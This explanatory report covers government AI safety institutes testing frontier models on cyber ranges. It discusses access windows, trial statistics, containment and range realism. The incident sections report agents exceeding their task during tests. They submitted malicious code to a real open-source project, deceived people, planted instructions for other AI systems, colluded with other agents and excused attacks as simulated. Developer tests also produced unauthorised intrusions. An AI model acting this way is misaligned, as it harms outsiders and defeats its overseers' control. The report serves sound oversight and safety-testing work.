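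The country's Cyber Security Agency is separate from the institute, and taking part in the exercise did not require a link between them. The Singapore University of Technology and Design built a small working water treatment plant, SWaT, for security research. Like the model plant at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, it would let testers see whether an agent's commands had a physical effect. The university runs the plant, so the institute would need an agreement to use it.

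Singapore also holds a regular red-teaming challenge for other countries. Japan's institute brought private security companies to the one in January 2026.

### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre at NIST, but the two are separate bodies. The Canadian government launched the institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years and placed it in the federal industry department. Much of its research goes through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that also coordinates Canada's AI strategy.

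Canadian researchers analysed hacking results in the joint exercise and tested how agents behave in Farsi. In some tests the agents appeared harder to attack in Farsi than in English. The team found many more failed tool calls in the Farsi records and concluded that the agents were failing to carry out the harmful instructions, not resisting them. It expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A model that fails on a cyber range because it mishandles its tools may likewise look safe, and one software update could fix that mishandling.

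The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the national cybersecurity agency, is part of Canada's signals intelligence service. Like the NSA, it would find it hard to publish a trial based on its secrets. The institute's part in the joint exercise avoided this problem because it used public tasks.

### France

France's institute, INESIA, has the closest formal tie to a cybersecurity agency. The government created it in January 2025 as a partnership between four existing bodies. These are the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE), and a government team that studies digital platforms (PEReN). The office that coordinates national security for the prime minister helps steer it.

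This brings security knowledge and experience of formal testing into one organisation, whereas most of the other institutes would have to arrange that through agreements. But because INESIA is a partnership, its own headcount or budget would be a poor guide to what it could do. That depends more on how many people and machines ANSSI and the other members would lend to a trial.

In the joint exercise, the French team supplied tasks in which an agent meets malicious instructions hidden in its data, and ran its own variations of the tests on fraud and leaks. One of the two agents in those tests behaved safely in 35 per cent of tasks in French and 24 per cent in English. The team advised against drawing strong conclusions from such totals, because they combined openly criminal requests with innocent ones that contained a trap, and a safe answer means something different in each case. An average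 across a cyber range and a set of puzzles would have the same problem.

### Three levels of testing

The table separates public hacking benchmarks from the two harder kinds of test. "Not confirmed" means it has not been established whether the institute can run that kind of test. Some of this work may be secret.

| Institute | Runs public hacking benchmarks | Runs its own cyber range | Tests unreleased models on that range |
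|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, ExploitBench in October 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Korea | Analysed Cybench and InterCode results in 2025; running them alone is not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Singapore | Not confirmed; ran agent tests on fraud and leaks in 2025 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Canada | Analysed Cybench and InterCode results in 2025; running them alone is not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
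| France | Not confirmed; ran variations of the tests on fraud and leaks in 2025 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

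## Is access before release long enough for a range trial?

Outside testers have usually had between a few days and three weeks with a frontier model before its release. The American framework of August 2026 allows up to 30 days. In that time a well-prepared team can measure how often a model completes an intrusion on a virtual network. The team cannot run many attempts on physical equipment, and it probably won't find out how much further the model would get with better tools or more tokens.

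### The periods on record

Developers disclose some access periods in their system cards, and testers disclose others in their reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the public figures. Miclchen gathered them with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked them, so individual entries may be wrong.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time reported |
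|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's outside red-teamers | About two and a half months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, with access from 4 weeks before release |
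| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Many pre-release tests have no published length, so these cases may not be typical. Few of them clearly concern hacking, and none is identified as a range trial. A range trial would probably need more time than most of these tests, because testers have to connect the model to a whole network and keep it working.

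The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that actual periods are often much shorter. Of the cases in the table, only GPT-4o and GPT-5 reached 20 business days.

### What the American clock counts

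According to CGTN (2026), the order's 30-day limit was a compromise between the draft's 90 days and the 14 that technology companies wanted. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, found no other significant difference between the draft and the signed order. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the order's maximum is about the same as the European minimum.

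The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, so testers have extra time if the public gets it later. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad launch 12 days after its limited launch, according to the Center for American Progress. A tester who still had access would have gained at least those 12 days.

Some of the 30 days may be spent testing whether a model is covered, because the order does not specify whether that testing counts towards the limit.

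British testers also depend on the American timetable. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. If the same request applied and an American team used all 30 days, a British team could start only when the trusted partners did.

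The US administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may now share models with both governments at once, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that UK AISI cannot compel them to.

### A thirty-day timetable

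Suppose a government team gets the full 30 days with a new model and wants to know how often the model can complete an intrusion. A trial has to include every stage below, though the length given for each stage is invented.

| Days | Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Legal terms | Agrees who may use the model, how to protect it and what the team may publish |
| 3–4 | Secure connection | Sets up accounts or installs the weights, and checks what can leave the range |
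| 5–7 | Fitting the tools | Adapts the agent's software to the new model |
| 8–10 | Pilot runs | Looks for refusals, faults in the range and token limits that are too low |
| 11–25 | Scored runs | Repeats the attack under fixed conditions and resets the network each time |
| 26–28 | Reading the logs | Checks how each run succeeded or failed, and whether the agent cheated |
| 29–30 | Reporting | Tells the developer and the government what it found |

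Teams spend half the period on work other than scored runs. Cutting the fitting and pilot runs to save time is risky. In Japan's first test of GLM-5.3, the wrong settings produced a score that was far too low, and a team with only a week might have reported it.

Reading the logs is also hard to speed up. Several hundred long runs would produce far more text than a few people could read in three days, so the team would need an automated monitor like the one UK AISI used in its study of cheating. People would then check the runs it flagged and a sample of the others.

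The developer planned to give the model to trusted partners on day 30, so a report delivered that day is too late to affect that decision. A team that wants to influence it has to share preliminary results earlier. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before GPT-5's release. That was enough time for OpenAI to delay the launch or add a filter, but probably not to retrain the model.

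### How much fifteen runs can tell

If each scored run takes a day, including the reset, a team using a single physical range, such as a model waterworks, gets 15 runs in 15 days. A team that can run 20 copies of a virtual network side by side gets 300 in the same time.

Say the agent completes 60 per cent of the runs in both cases, which is 9 of 15 or 180 of 300. The true completion rate, meaning the share it would complete if the team could repeat the trial forever, may be higher or lower. A 95 per cent Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. It contains every rate *p* for which

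|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where *n* is the number of runs and p̂ is the share the agent completed. The right-hand side is roughly how far luck would normally move the result away from *p*. If the observed result is further away than that, the interval leaves *p* out. Over many trials, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the true rate.

For 9 successes in 15 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 36 to 80 per cent. For 180 successes in 300, it is 54 to 65 per cent. If a government asked for extra safeguards whenever a model could complete more than half its attempts, 300 runs would be enough to show that this model had passed the threshold, but 15 would leave that uncertain.

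The same arithmetic shows what the other proposed windows would have meant, if the work around the scored runs still took 15 days.

| Length of access | Days for scored runs | One physical range | 20 virtual copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | No runs | No runs |
| 30 days | 15 | 15 runs, 36 to 80% | 300 runs, 54 to 65% |
| 90 days | 75 | 75 runs, 49 to 70% | 1,500 runs, 57 to 62% |

The cut from 90 days to 30 therefore harms trials on physical equipment most. On a virtual network, running more copies can make up for having fewer days. Three days of scored runs on 20 copies would give 60 runs and an interval of 47 to 71 per cent, narrower than the interval from 15 days on the single physical range.

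Running more copies costs money and requires the developer's cooperation. UK AISI estimated that the tokens for one attempt with Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 300 runs would cost about $25,500. A government could afford that, but the developer would have to supply enough computing power for 20 agents at once, possibly just as it was preparing to launch the model.

Published trials are much smaller than either version of the example. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (interval about 31 to 83 per cent), and the earlier one in 3 of 10 (about 11 to 60 per cent), so the intervals overlap widely. If the checkpoints were equally able, chance would split the nine successes with a gap of three or more about 37 per cent of the time. The scores on The Last Ones alone therefore do not prove that the later checkpoint was better, though its success on Cooling Tower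 suggests that it was.

Small trials can also miss rare successes. If a model completes an intrusion in 5 per cent of attempts, there is a 46 per cent chance that it will fail all 15 runs (0.95¹⁵). In 300 runs it would almost certainly succeed at least once. This matters because an attacker who pays only for tokens can keep trying. One verified success is enough to prove that the model can complete the intrusion, so a short trial is better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

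The interval accounts only for random variation between runs. Three hundred runs on copies of one network measure the agent's chance of success on that network precisely, but on another network the agent might get no further than the first machine. The interval also leaves out errors caused by poor tools, wrong settings, a faulty range or undetected cheating, and more runs would not correct them.

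### What a short trial misses

Longer runs might get further, since AISI expects recent models to keep improving beyond its cap of 100 million tokens. Extra copies of the network would not shorten a run much, because an agent has to finish one step before it can start the next. If a run with 100 million tokens takes a day, a run with a billion would take about ten days. The 30-day timetable would leave time for only one such run on each copy of the network.

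People also find better ways to use a model after they have worked with it for a while. UK AISI tests models on individual hacking tasks using simple software around the model, and says the results understate what models can do with stronger software. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious dangers, because they have no time to design new methods, build tools for the particular model or rerun failed tests. This argument is based on earlier studies and discussions with experts, not on an experiment comparing short and long trials of the same model.

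Apollo Research, a testing organisation, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the model's launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. More computing power would not have solved that problem, since the experiments did not yet exist.

The tested model may also differ from the released one. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and Mythos Preview's scores rose from one checkpoint to the next. A trial that ends before the last round of training may therefore give a score that is out of date by release day.

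### Why developers want short windows

The simplest reason is the release schedule. A company earns nothing from the public on a finished model until it is released, and a competitor may launch first. Investors also see the delay as a cost. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called government control over releases "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Other investors and executives told Axios they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. A fixed testing period would at least let a company plan its launch.

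A longer trial also takes up more of the developer's staff time. Staff have to supervise the testers' access, answer technical questions and keep an unfinished model running, often while they prepare the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate this work, as firms in other industries do for outside audits.

Developers also worry about leaks, because testers may learn how a company builds its models and carry that knowledge to a rival whose models they also test. A dishonest tester could also use a version without safeguards for a real attack. These risks are good reasons to limit who gets access and to record what they do, but weaker reasons to keep the access period short, because a thief with full access might need only a few hours.

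Finally, the model may still be changing, so a developer that gave testers a month might have to give them an unfinished version. Testers want more time, but they also want to test the version that the public will use.

### Ways to make more time

Testers could start on an earlier checkpoint, find its weaknesses and adapt their tools to it, then repeat fewer runs on the final version. With 300 runs on the early version and 60 on the final one, they would notice a rise in the completion rate from 30 to 60 per cent but would probably miss a rise from 60 to 65 per cent. The developer would have to support two trials and expose the model for longer.

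Safety is also a reason to start testing before the 30 days begin. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that developers use new models internally before release, and that a test just before launch cannot catch anything that goes wrong during training or internal use. Extending the window by a week or two would still start the tests too late to catch those problems.

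A standing connection between the testers and each developer would save the first four days of the timetable. The American centre already has agreements with five companies, so it may not have to renegotiate the basic terms for every model. Charnock and colleagues describe technical protections that could make such a connection safer, including accounts that expire automatically and records of everything the testers do. The drawback is that someone would have to guard a permanent route to unreleased models, even when no trial is under way.

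The testers can also build their ranges before a model arrives and rehearse on a public model to find missing files and broken machines. In the timetable, a standing connection and a tested range might free about a week for scored runs. That would raise the number of runs on physical equipment from 15 to 22, which narrows the interval only slightly. A second physical plant would help more, but it could cost far more than another virtual copy. Testers also need to replace virtual ranges once models complete them every time.

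Hiring more testers would save time on fitting tools, reading logs and designing experiments, but it would not shorten an individual run. It would also give more people access to the model, which is one of the developers' objections.

Staged release gives testers more time without keeping the model from everyone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out a plan to open GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company could sell the rest of the model while keeping the riskiest part under tighter control. This works only if the safeguards on the public version hold and the early users can be trusted with abilities that testers are still measuring.

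The government can make a staged release a condition of launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 was the first model whose launch the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict in advance. Partners that get a model weeks before everyone else gain time to repair their systems, but they may also gain an advantage over competitors the government left out.

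After release, testers can take as long as they need. They can try larger budgets, borrow tools that other users have invented and be sure they are testing the version the public has. Without a special agreement, though, they face the public model's filters and rate limits, either of which may hide its real ability. A developer that learns of a dangerous result can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw a closed model, but by then criminals may have used it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a dangerous result mostly helps defenders prepare.

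## What happens when a tested agent acts outside the range?

In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI test used their internet access to target real people and organisations. The institute found no lasting harm but paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months, twice as long as the American framework allows for a whole trial. Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported agents reaching systems they were not meant to touch. A test site therefore has to decide how much of the outside world an agent may reach, which affects both the safety of the trial and its results.

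### The July 2026 incident

AISI compared a new range it had built with an existing one by running seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. Virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems. AISI gave the agents open internet access to let them download tools, as a human attacker would.

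Between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the task in ten runs. AISI counted 19 separate actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and deceived people to win approval. Agents also sent harmful material directly to people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

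The nine runs are a poor basis for estimating how often Mythos 5 would do this again, because agents in some later runs built on those leftovers from earlier ones. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 35 per cent. Testers can restore every machine on a range between runs, but not the internet. The leftovers might also help a later agent with the challenge itself, which would distort the scores.

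The attempts failed mainly because people were careful. A maintainer of the open-source project refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. However, the behaviour had started three days earlier, and the runs were not being monitored in real time.

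The agents used a connection that the testers had given them, so a stronger virtual machine would not have prevented the incident. They had not broken out of the virtual machines, and AISI found no sign that they had tried to. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accurately described the event as the institute accidentally attacking other companies.

### Why the agents went beyond the task

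AISI attributes the behavior partly to the agents' persistence. The challenge was hard, and in some runs the testers made it harder with a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole cause, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

The testers had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they assumed the models' training made such an instruction unnecessary. They had decided to allow open internet access when testing earlier, weaker models, and AISI says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

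The agent might be excused if it thought everyone it met was part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation, running models in it and asking them about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, which was true in the rebuilt version, but its justifications were invalid. It is harder to excuse that Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

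Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, mentioning a simulation could excuse almost anything a model did in a test.

Testers can also use the rebuilt evaluation to look for this tendency more safely. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A test site could run simulations like these before deciding whether to give a new model any outside connection.

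### What AISI changed

The institute resumed most of its testing around 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes, which its teams made with support from the NCSC:

- Staff now control internet access more tightly. They have to justify it for each evaluation, where previously it was the default for cyber tests.
- Monitors watch evaluations as they run. AISI had promised in August that these would be able to flag or block actions outside the task.
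- Staff have reviewed how they design tests. They plan for an agent that exceeds its instructions, and check that the intended route to a solution works.

AISI already had the means to make the first change. It used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations but had exempted cyber tests, where the agents were best equipped to misuse a connection.

AISI called this work a first phase, and it covers "most" of its testing, not all. In August AISI was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and agreeing the scope of an independent review by METR. The containment will need repeated testing as models improve. In another post, AISI (2026) set the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

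Range results were appearing again by early December, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

### Incidents at the developers

AISI knew that its agents were online, but in four incidents Anthropic wrongly believed that the test was offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during evaluations built by one partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. This false information gave Claude a better excuse than Mythos 5 had at AISI.

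Anthropic first found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of runs in which it believed Claude could have gone online. It later came across more runs with internet access that the search had missed, including one with a fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The reviewed runs were mostly by Claude models, so a blind spot common to those models could have affected the result. Institutes auditing their old tests could also miss incidents if they check only the tests they have listed as online, because that list may be wrong.

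On 23 October, Anthropic published its own study of the July incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It reports that Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations, while AISI had found no real-world harm. The two accounts are compatible, since a maintainer who has to deal with false identities and malicious code is affected even if the code is never accepted.

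OpenAI had also disclosed by early August that its models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. AISI concluded from these incidents and its own that harm can come from capable agents that exceed their authority in internal research or testing, as well as from people who misuse public models.

Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators suspected the developers' incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI's incident makes that less plausible, because the institute has no model to sell and saw similar behaviour in models from two companies.

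### What NIST asks of a test site

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the practices apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Range trials before release often involve both.

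The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The July incident would count because the definition includes implicit limits, even though AISI had not forbidden its agents to contact outsiders. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not. For example, connecting a range to the internet by mistake could qualify even if no agent used the connection.

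The practices fall into five stages, which the table compares with what AISI did in July, before the guidance existed.

| Stage | What the agencies ask for | AISI in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Minimal access, clear limits in the instructions, and network traffic through a monitored gateway | Open internet access and no instruction to leave outsiders alone |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity, with monitors that are themselves secure | General monitoring raised the alarm on the fourth day |
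| Respond | Keep the evidence and shut the activity down | Staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | The riskiest tests stopped until about 1 October |
| Report | Work with the people affected, notify the government and inform the public | AISI contacted GitHub and others, then published a report on 4 August |

By this measure, AISI's weaknesses were in preparation and detection.

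Some of the agencies' detailed advice suits a range. They want testers to discard each machine after one use and to limit communication between agents. Discarding a machine would not have removed what the agents left on public websites, but restricting access to those websites would have stopped the agents from cooperating there. Testers should also expect agents to find and exploit faults in the controls frequently. This is almost certain on a range, because the agent's task is to find and exploit faults, and it may not distinguish faults the engineers planted from ones they overlooked.

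The agencies also advise testing the controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. They say AI systems should do this testing only where an action outside the task could not harm critical systems. A national laboratory with industrial equipment would therefore need to make sure that an agent attacking a replica waterworks cannot reach one that is in service.

Australia's guidance covers cyber tests more directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) is meant for higher-risk tests, including those where testers have reduced or disabled a model's safeguards. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to issue passwords and other credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards. In July, AISI had relied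 on the model's training. Adding a sentence to the prompt would have been sensible, but the main protection would still have been the agents' good behaviour.

All of this guidance is voluntary, and it is mostly for testers, not for the people their agents might attack. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The American practices ask testers to set up a channel for reports from outsiders, but a software maintainer who receives suspicious code has no way to know that it came from a government test, and so would not know whom to tell.

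NIST is planning further work after a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), this could include revising its general guidelines on cyber incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. An institute that tests another organisation's model is not clearly a developer, a deployer or a user. If the test goes wrong, the developer may have removed the filters, the institute may have opened the connection, and neither may have expected the result.

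### Isolation and realism

A real intruder can look up a program's manual, download a new tool or read about a flaw announced that morning, while an agent on an isolated range has only what the testers gave it. If the agent fails, the testers may not know whether it lacked the ability or the software. An internet connection can help them rule out missing software as the cause, but it exposes outsiders to some of the test's risk.

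There are options between these extremes.

| Connection | What the agent can use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whatever is already on its machine | It may fail because a common tool is missing |
| Stored copies of software and manuals | Whatever the testers thought to copy | The copies go out of date, and the testers may have left something out |
| Approved websites through a monitored gateway | Current tools and information | An approved website may also let the agent post material |
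| Open internet with live monitoring | Almost everything a real intruder has | The agent may cause harm before anyone stops it |

Approved websites have a serious drawback. GitHub holds much of the software that a hacking agent might need, but it is also where the Mythos 5 agent submitted its malicious code. Testers would have to control what an agent can do on a website as well as which websites it can visit. Allowing downloads but blocking posts and new accounts would preserve most of the benefit.

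For many range trials, stored copies are probably enough. The engineers designed the route through the network, so they know which tools it requires and can supply several alternatives. They can also watch which downloads agents attempt during pilot runs and add the useful ones. Isolating the range also prevents agents from looking up the solution on the web, which is one of the forms of cheating AISI found.

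Testers could measure how isolation affects a model's performance by running the same model with stored copies and with a monitored gateway. If the model completed 60 per cent of runs with the gateway and 50 per cent without it, testers would need about 390 runs of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. At the $85 per attempt that AISI estimated for Opus 4.6, the tokens for all of these runs, about 780, would cost about $66,000. A large institute could afford that once, to settle its policy, but not for every new model.

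Stored copies are less useful when the attack depends on people. Intruders often trick an employee into handing over a password, and a range with no employees can't test this. Letting an agent try it on real strangers is unacceptable. One alternative, based on Järviniemi and colleagues' replicas, is to simulate the people as well as the machines, though simulated employees may be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

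Even with the internet cut off, the agent's software still has to exchange text with a model running on the developer's computers, unless the developer has supplied the weights. Testers can put that link outside the agent's control, but they must then check that no other route exists. Anthropic's four incidents happened because there was a route its testers did not know about. Before each trial, staff could try to reach an outside address from every machine on the range, which takes little time and would catch the simplest mistakes.

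An agent can also learn a lot about its testers from inside a sealed environment. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It did no harm, but a secret range would need to keep such details from the agent, particularly if the model's text is sent outside the facility.

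### Do government sites have an advantage?

Governments already have classified networks that are physically or cryptographically separate from the internet, and staff who maintain and check that separation as part of their normal work. This is an advantage over a company that sets up a temporary environment for each test. The drawback is that the developer has to let its model onto a system cleared for secret data.

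In July, AISI used virtual machines in its own research environment instead of that kind of network, and deliberately connected them to the internet. Being part of the government did not prevent the incident, and a private tester could have made the same mistake or avoided it by refusing the connection.

Being a government body may have helped AISI after the incident. It could call on the NCSC for help with its new controls, and it published its report a week after the discovery. It also had less reason than a developer to play down what the models had done, though it had its own reputation to protect. One well-handled incident is limited evidence of how other government bodies would respond.

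The argument from legal authority is weaker. AISI cannot compel developers to supply models, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes AISI's role as contributing to technical standards without seeking to impose requirements. British intelligence agencies can obtain warrants to interfere with computers, but AISI is a research organisation inside a civilian department. Even a warrant would not help much in a case like this one, because it authorises action against a chosen target and the Mythos 5 agent picked its own target.

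Government involvement can also make an incident worse. If an agent on a government network attacked a company abroad, the victim's government might take it for a deliberate operation, especially if the agent had hidden where the traffic came from. Wentz warned of a similar mistake by American officials, who might misread the theft of a model from a weapons laboratory. A government site therefore has an extra reason to keep its agents offline and to decide in advance whom to contact abroad.

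The public record does not show whether governments or developers run safer tests. Developers have disclosed more incidents, but they run far more tests, judging by Anthropic's 481 million records. Intelligence agencies do not publish a count of their tests or incidents. If an agent left a classified range, the people it affected might never learn where the attack came from.

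## Can only governments build realistic enough target networks?

Private companies and universities can already build most of what makes a target network realistic, and a security company helped build the hardest range that UK AISI has used. Governments have a clear advantage in providing copies of classified networks and large industrial equipment. It is unknown whether that advantage would change anyone's conclusion about a model, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same model, with the same tools and budget, on a public range and a government one.

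### Who makes the claim

Hardly anyone argues that only governments can build realistic enough target networks. Microsoft comes closest in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, its May 2026 announcement of agreements with the American and British institutes. It wrote that national security testing needs expertise "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with. But Microsoft had a reason to praise its new partners, and it was writing about expertise in general, not about building networks. Anthropic's similar remark about Pacific Northwest National Laboratory concerned only one model of a water plant.

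*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a Washington think tank report, argues that companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks. It also says that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI, and that the government is still catching up. Together, these points support cooperation more than they support leaving the work to governments.

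A third argument comes from other industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine American auditing regimes. In aviation, public bodies design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more when the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. All four conditions apply to a range trial of a frontier model. However, the study describes how industries divide the work and does not measure which division works best. It also concerns who should run a test, which is a separate question from who can build the target.

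The strongest case for governments also draws on what they own and know. A trial is most informative if the target resembles something a capable attacker would want to enter. Intelligence agencies know about intrusions that never became public, and governments run some of the networks that foreign spies most want to enter. Governments also own scarce industrial equipment, may hold captured malware and unpublished attack methods, and employ people who defend networks against real intruders every day. They can classify a range's design to keep it out of a model's training data.

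A company might match any one of these advantages but would struggle to match them all. Companies also have worse incentives. A range builder earns more by selling the same network many times than by building a new one for each test, and a developer that tests its own model may be content with a target the model fails to breach.

### The parts of a realistic network

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute began to build its own ranges. Most hacking puzzles ran only on Linux, although corporate networks depend heavily on Windows. Every machine could reach every other machine, there were few false leads, and nobody was monitoring the network. Each fault has a different remedy, and governments are better placed to supply some remedies than others.

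| Part | Who can supply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Governments, companies and universities | Servers, and engineers to keep the machines consistent |
| Ordinary user activity | Any organisation with records of its own, or people who write scripts to imitate staff | Removing private data, and keeping scripts from becoming repetitive |
| Old and varied software | Almost anyone | Licences and installation |
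| Physical equipment | Mainly governments, with some universities | Buildings, machinery and slow resets |
| Active defenders | Anyone who can spare them | Skilled people's time, or the work of building AI defenders |
| Alarms | Security companies | Licences and tuning |
| Secrecy of the design | Governments and private evaluators | Outsiders can't check the result |

Published trials give little evidence that governments test models on larger networks than others can build. The Last Ones, UK AISI's main range until this autumn, has about 20 machines, while a range published by Liu and colleagues at a university in Shanghai has 156. The US military can build replica networks with thousands of machines, but it has not published a trial of a frontier model on one.

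A large network can still be a poor test. Some software builds ranges automatically by combining weaknesses from a list, so making a large one takes little work. Ghanem objects that such networks lack a coherent story. On a real network, a document on one machine may describe the layout of another part of the network, and an intruder who reads it can use that information hours later. Somebody has to plan the whole network to create clues like that.

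A university or company can set up the software without special authority. Ghanem's team ran virtual machines on powerful but ordinary servers, which let them choose the operating systems, control which machines could communicate and install unpatched programs fairly safely. It would be harder to learn which twenty-year-old programs real organisations still depend on, but those organisations know.

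User activity is harder for anyone to simulate. Staff log in, send email and leave sessions open, which gives an intruder passwords to steal and traffic to hide in. A company could replay records of its own staff's activity after removing private details. A government has no obvious advantage, except in imitating the staff of a secret agency.

Governments are clearly ahead, by contrast, in physical equipment. The FBI has built a replica town of 22,000 square feet (about 2,000 square metres) in Huntsville, Alabama, with houses, a hospital, a power company and 200 servers (Constantin, 2026, *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks*). The bureau uses it to train investigators and has not announced any trial of an AI model there. The national laboratories also have industrial sites, and universities have smaller ones.

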